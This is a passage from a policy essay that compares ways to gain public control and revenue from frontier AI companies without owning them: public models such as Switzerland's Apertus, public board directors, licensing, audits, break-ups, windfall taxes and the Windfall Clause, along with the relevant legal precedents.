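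The British Parliament can nationalize a company by passing an ordinary law, which British courts can't strike down. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property less strictly than the Fifth Amendment does. In 1986 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain could pay the owners of nationalized aircraft and shipbuilding companies less than full market value. When Britain took over the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, it told the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support. The shareholders got nothing, and the European court later rejected their complaint.

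EU treaties let each country choose between public and private ownership, but they limit subsidies. The EU's top court has also struck down many golden shares because they discouraged investors from other member states. A European government could take only the assets within its jurisdiction. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could nationalize the company's British business, but Google would keep its American data centers and any copies of the models there.

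If the US government took over an AI developer, foreign investors could sue in US courts for the value of their shares, because the Supreme Court decided in 1931 that citizens of friendly countries have the same right to compensation as Americans. Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX both joined OpenAI's November funding round, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, and Singapore's GIC owns part of Anthropic.

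Some of them could also seek compensation under a treaty. The US trade agreement with Singapore lets investors take expropriation claims to international arbitration, so GIC could bring one even if an American court had upheld the share tax. The United States has no such agreement with the United Arab Emirates. Even GIC's claim might be blocked, because these agreements usually let the two countries' tax authorities stop a case by agreeing that the tax isn't an expropriation.

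## Could the same aims be met without owning the companies?

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic could cost trillions of dollars, and a tax that took half of their stock would probably lose in court. Supporters of public ownership therefore have good reason to look for cheaper ways to meet their aims. They want a public say in decisions about frontier AI, a public share of the money, and protection from executives or officials who would misuse the power that AI gives them. These aims can conflict under public ownership, because a president with a say over every developer could misuse that power.

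### A public developer alongside the private ones

In a June 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued for leaving OpenAI and Anthropic in private hands. They proposed that the public get money through taxes and influence through a public option, which private products would have to match or beat to win customers. Two months later, they proposed nationalizing the two companies if investors gave up on them.

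They prefer this to Senator Sanders's bill because an owner wants its companies to grow. Norway's shareholdings haven't turned oil companies green, they argue, and the country's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. But Norway depends on oil mostly through its 78% tax and its direct stakes in the fields. The example therefore also counts against their own plan, because a government that taxed AI heavily would want AI companies to grow too.

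The case for an American public option also rests on national security. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the federal government should own data centers, train its own models and hire the staff to do it. They worry about the government depending on a few suppliers and their owners' opinions. Elon Musk, for example, acknowledged in 2023 that he had withheld his Starlink satellite service to prevent a Ukrainian attack. A government with its own developer could do the work itself if a supplier refused or overcharged, and suppliers who knew this would probably offer better terms.

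Sitaraman and Pascal also want public employees to be the first people to encounter any AI system that might threaten humanity. They would work in a classified facility, with no investors waiting for a product. But if a public laboratory trailed any company by even a few months, that company's engineers would encounter the dangerous system first.

Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing as a contractor, criticized Sitaraman and Pascal's paper almost line by line. He would "love to hear the long-form version" of their argument that public AI would speed up innovation. He points out that the government went to the moon and built nuclear weapons when no company could profit from doing so, whereas AI companies already compete fiercely. A public developer would have to duplicate their data centers and recruit from the same small group of researchers. Lockwood thinks it is absurd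 to expect "more affordable mission-driven staff" in AI. He also asks what would happen to an expensive data center when Congress failed to pass a budget.

A public AI developer could solve the budget problem by selling its services, just as the Tennessee Valley Authority funds itself by selling power. Lockwood's objection about speed is much harder to answer. Sitaraman and Pascal rely on the federal government's long record of research breakthroughs, but that record shows only that a government can start a technology, not that it can overtake companies already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

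The argument for making the government independent of private suppliers is stronger. Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a product from the government over a policy disagreement, and said he couldn't picture a successful one doing so. Anthropic came close in 2026, when it refused to drop its limits on military use. The Pentagon still had other suppliers, and it then signed agreements with seven other companies. Even so, a public model could do work that private suppliers refused without being the best available.

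### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland has already built a public model. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes, the larger with 70 billion weights.

Apertus had a tiny budget by the industry's standards. ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* puts the board's grant at 20 million Swiss francs, or roughly $25 million, for 2025 to 2028. The grant covers the whole Swiss AI Initiative, which has other projects besides Apertus. The supercomputing center added more than 10 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip used for one hour). Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, also contributed (Swisscom, 2025).

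If a GPU hour is worth $2.50, the computing time was worth about as much as the grant. Together they equal about half a day of OpenAI's 2025 spending on data centers and computing, though including university salaries would raise the Swiss total.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that training the larger model took about 6 million GPU hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. Early runs were erratic, and engineers had to track down slow storage, a faulty chip driver and a bug in the operating system. The team estimates that, with those problems fixed, it could train the same model in about 90 days.

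The training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations, about two-thirds of the Sanders bill's threshold for counting a model as AI. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about three times as many calculations.

Apertus is unusually open. Companies that publish a model's weights usually keep the training data secret. The Swiss team published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that prepare the data. It also excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages copied before the owners opted out. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives the larger Apertus model 89 out of 100, tied for the highest score, and gives OpenAI's o3 model 6.

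A public developer can become less open over time, though. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades developers' public summaries of their training data. It gave the first Apertus release 92.9% for transparency, but its assessment *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the next version only 54.2%, mainly because that version's summary mentions web crawlers without explaining how the team used them.

Apertus was years behind the frontier when it came out. It scored 69.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Llama 3.3, a free model of the same size that Meta had released nine months earlier, scored 87.5%. OpenAI had reported 70% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, although its test conditions were different. The gap with Llama 3.3 was wider in mathematics, where Apertus solved 30.8% of a set of competition problems and Llama 3.3 solved 60.3%.

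Openness doesn't explain all of this gap, because OLMo 2, a fully open model less than half the size of Apertus, scored 77.9% on the general knowledge test. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most rival models had been through an extra stage of training that improves mathematics and coding, and Apertus hadn't yet. Apertus did better with languages. Its training data covers 1,811 of them, and it beat all the other fully open models in a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages.

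The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It can interpret images and has an optional mode for working through a problem before answering. It can also take in four times as much text at once as before, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Public AI expects Apertus 2 within months. CSCS (2026) quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, as saying that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies." The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a news outlet in Basel uses it to search years of local parliamentary transcripts.

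These are good uses of a public model, and they don't require one near the frontier. But full control of Apertus gives Swiss public institutions no say over ChatGPT. The public gets a free tool but no share of any company's profits. Private developers are unlikely to delay a release or lower a price because of a model this far behind.

A public developer at the frontier couldn't be as open as Apertus. If it published the weights of a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra, criminals could use the model too. It would have to keep its most dangerous models closed, and citizens would then have to trust it much as they now have to trust the companies.

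### Public directors without public shares

Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan in 2026, proposed giving the public a majority on every frontier developer's board. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* reserves "50%+1" of the seats for directors whom officials appoint or voters elect. These directors could not work for a major technology company afterwards. El-Sayed also supports taking half of the companies' stock, but Congress could create the board seats without taking any.

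A public majority on the board would have more control than the fund in the Sanders bill. On a board of eleven, six public directors could dismiss the chief executive or stop a release without anyone else's support, while a fund with half the seats could only tie the vote. Private shareholders would keep all the profits and could still vote on mergers.

El-Sayed cites Norway's seats on the board of Equinor as a precedent, but Norway's influence comes from owning 67% of the shares. The Federal Reserve, his other example, is closer to his plan. Private banks own the stock of the 12 regional Reserve Banks, but the Fed's governors appoint three of the nine directors at each one.

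A minority of public directors may not achieve much. From 1864 the president appointed five directors of the Union Pacific Railroad, who weren't allowed to own its stock. They failed to stop insiders from making the railroad pay inflated prices to a construction company that the insiders owned. El-Sayed's directors could outvote the insiders but would still depend on managers for information.

Germany has decades of experience with directors whom shareholders don't choose. Under a 1976 law, workers elect half of the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, and this board appoints and dismisses the top managers. If a vote is tied twice, the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, gets an extra vote, so the owners can win if they stay united. Germany's constitutional court upheld the law in 1979 partly for that reason.

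The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 change in Germany's rules for smaller companies, where workers elect a third of the board. They found no sign that worker directors reduced investment. But El-Sayed's plan goes further than either German rule, because owners would no longer have the final say. American shareholders would probably sue, arguing that the government had taken control of their property without paying for it.

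The voters in a company election are also easier to identify than those in a public one. El-Sayed leaves open who would appoint the public directors. If the president did, he would control every frontier developer without buying any of them. If voters elected the directors nationwide, AI companies and their critics could spend heavily on the campaigns, and few voters would know much about the candidates.

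### Licenses and audits

Under a licensing law, a developer would need an agency's permission before it trained or released certain models. El-Sayed wants an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Senator Sanders's separate bill with Representative Casar would also require approval. The agency could refuse a dangerous release, but it couldn't choose a company's managers or make the company work on something more useful. The owners would keep the profits and control every decision the license didn't cover.

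An audit is weaker because an auditor can only report what it finds. In September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois's SB 315 is a legislative approach to outside audits. Unlike the accord, a statute can penalize a company that skips its audit or ignores the results.

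Audits also work badly if companies choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported false readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories were randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. An AI audit law could copy this design, but it would need enough auditors who understand frontier models and don't hope to work for the developers.

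*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system of competing private certifiers that the government would authorize and supervise. A developer could choose to meet one certifier's standards. In return, people harmed when the developer's customers misused its models couldn't sue the developer. Ball thinks competing private bodies would adapt faster than a central regulator. Because developers might all choose the most lenient certifier, he includes safeguards against this.

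Ball's plan would also remove some of the pressure that lawsuits put on developers. In the earlier example of two developers racing to release a model, both waited once they had to pay the average cost of accidents. Certified developers would no longer have to pay for accidents caused by customers' misuse, so the plan would protect the public only if the certifiers were strict. A developer could also refuse to join and face lawsuits instead. The public would have no direct say in either case.

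### Breaking up the companies

Another approach is to divide the companies' power among more owners. Sitaraman and Pascal would stop chip makers, cloud companies and model developers from owning one another. They compare this to old rules that kept railroads out of the coal business. A railroad that owned mines could refuse to carry its rivals' coal or overcharge them. El-Sayed would make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up their controlling interests in frontier developers.

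Under El-Sayed's rule, Google and Meta would lose their own laboratories, while Microsoft and Amazon might be able to keep their large, non-controlling stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Without Google's advertising profits, its former laboratory would have to raise money from investors, as its rivals do, which could make it less cautious.

Lockwood doubts the danger is real. He points out that combining stages of production can be a disadvantage, as it was for Intel, which both designs and makes its chips, while Nvidia only designs its own. But Google's large holding of Anthropic stock could weaken competition whether or not it makes either company more efficient.

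Existing law would be a slow way to break up AI companies. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. A year later the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had become competitors. AI developers would be even harder to break up, since the lead among them changes so often that a court might not find a monopoly. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to do it.

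A break-up would also leave the wealth with the current owners. When the Supreme Court divided Standard Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in each of the new companies and became richer. Breaking up the AI companies would give the public neither money nor a vote. Each developer would have less power, but more companies would have a reason to release models early.

Sitaraman and Pascal would also make chip makers, cloud companies and developers serve all customers on equal terms. This would stop a cloud company from cutting off a start-up that competes with it. It would also stop OpenAI from limiting Astra's full hacking abilities to a list of approved testers, unless the law made an exception for dangerous products. The rule doesn't settle whether the company or the government should then decide who gets access.

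### Taxes and pledges

The public can collect money from AI companies without owning shares in them. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, and others want to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, according to Schneier on Security. Energy use is easy to measure, and a tax on it is hard to avoid unless a company moves its computers abroad. A company would owe the tax even in a year without profits.

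But an energy tax couldn't raise anything close to the income Sanders promises from his fund. If American data centers use 250 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $2.5 billion, or about $7 for each American. Raising the $350 billion Sanders expects to pay out each year would take a tax of $1.40 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 15 times what American factories pay for electricity. The tax would also fall on ordinary data centers that store photographs or process bank payments.

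A tax on unusually high profits would come closer to giving the public a share of AI's windfall. In the earlier example, the developer's investors needed $60 billion a year. A 50% tax on profit above that level would raise $20 billion in a year when the company earned $100 billion, and nothing in a year when it earned $60 billion or less.

Congress taxed excess profits during both world wars and the Korean War. Because such a tax falls on income, it is much more likely to survive a court challenge than a tax on shares. But companies would have good reason to overstate what they had invested or to move profits abroad. A developer could also avoid the tax for years by spending its income on new data centers. The tax would give the public no say in how companies earn their profits.

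The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would rely on a promise instead of a tax. A company would commit itself, before anyone knew which developer would succeed, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A company that doubts it will ever earn so much would expect to lose little by making this promise. If the clause took 20% of annual profits above $1.2 trillion, or about 1% of the world's output, a developer that earned $200 billion would owe nothing, and one that earned $2 trillion would owe $160 billion.

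A company may want to withdraw a promise to share its profits when keeping it becomes expensive. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. It removed the cap in its 2025 reorganization, and the nonprofit received stock instead. A binding contract would be harder to escape, but someone outside the company would need the right to enforce it. The owners would also still make every decision about AI, including whether to pursue enormous profits.

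### Decisions that nobody foresaw

The table compares these alternatives. It assumes that each works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Alternative | Public say | Public money | Protection from misuse of power | What private owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public option | Full at the public developer, none elsewhere | None, but cheap or free services | An independent model if companies refuse to serve the public | Everything at their own companies |
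| Majority of public directors | Strong | None | Depends on who appoints them | Profits and shareholder votes |
| Licensing | A veto over the decisions it covers | None | Strong against dangerous releases, but officials could abuse the veto | Profits and all other decisions |
| Outside audit | None | None | Reveals some problems | Profits and the final decision |
| Break-up | None | None | Less power for each company, but perhaps a faster race | Profits and control of smaller companies |
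| Tax on high profits | None | Large if profits are large | None | All decisions and the remaining profits |
| Windfall Clause | None | Large only if profits are enormous and the promise holds | None | All decisions and most profits |

No single option meets all three aims, but a combination could come close. Licensing would give the public a veto, a profit tax would raise money, and a small public developer would give the licensing agency access to people who had trained a large model. Congress would have to pass and fund all three measures.

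An advocate of ownership can reply, with good reason, that rules written in advance can't cover decisions nobody foresaw. Ball describes an example from AI law, where rules applied only to models above a certain threshold, often the amount of computing used in training. Developers then found they could greatly improve a model's reasoning with further training after the main run. Many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models, which were plainly at the frontier.

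Ball would deal with this by regulating companies instead of models, so that the rules also covered a developer's research, internal use of AI and safety practices. Congress could go further and let an agency stop anything at a frontier developer that the agency considered dangerous. But American courts are wary of such broad powers, and since 2024 they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A developer could therefore challenge the agency over each new kind of danger, and the public's protection might depend on how quickly a judge ruled.

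If a new training method alarmed the company's own engineers, an owner with residual control rights could order them to stop without waiting for a judge. But a majority of public directors could give the same order even if the public owned no shares.
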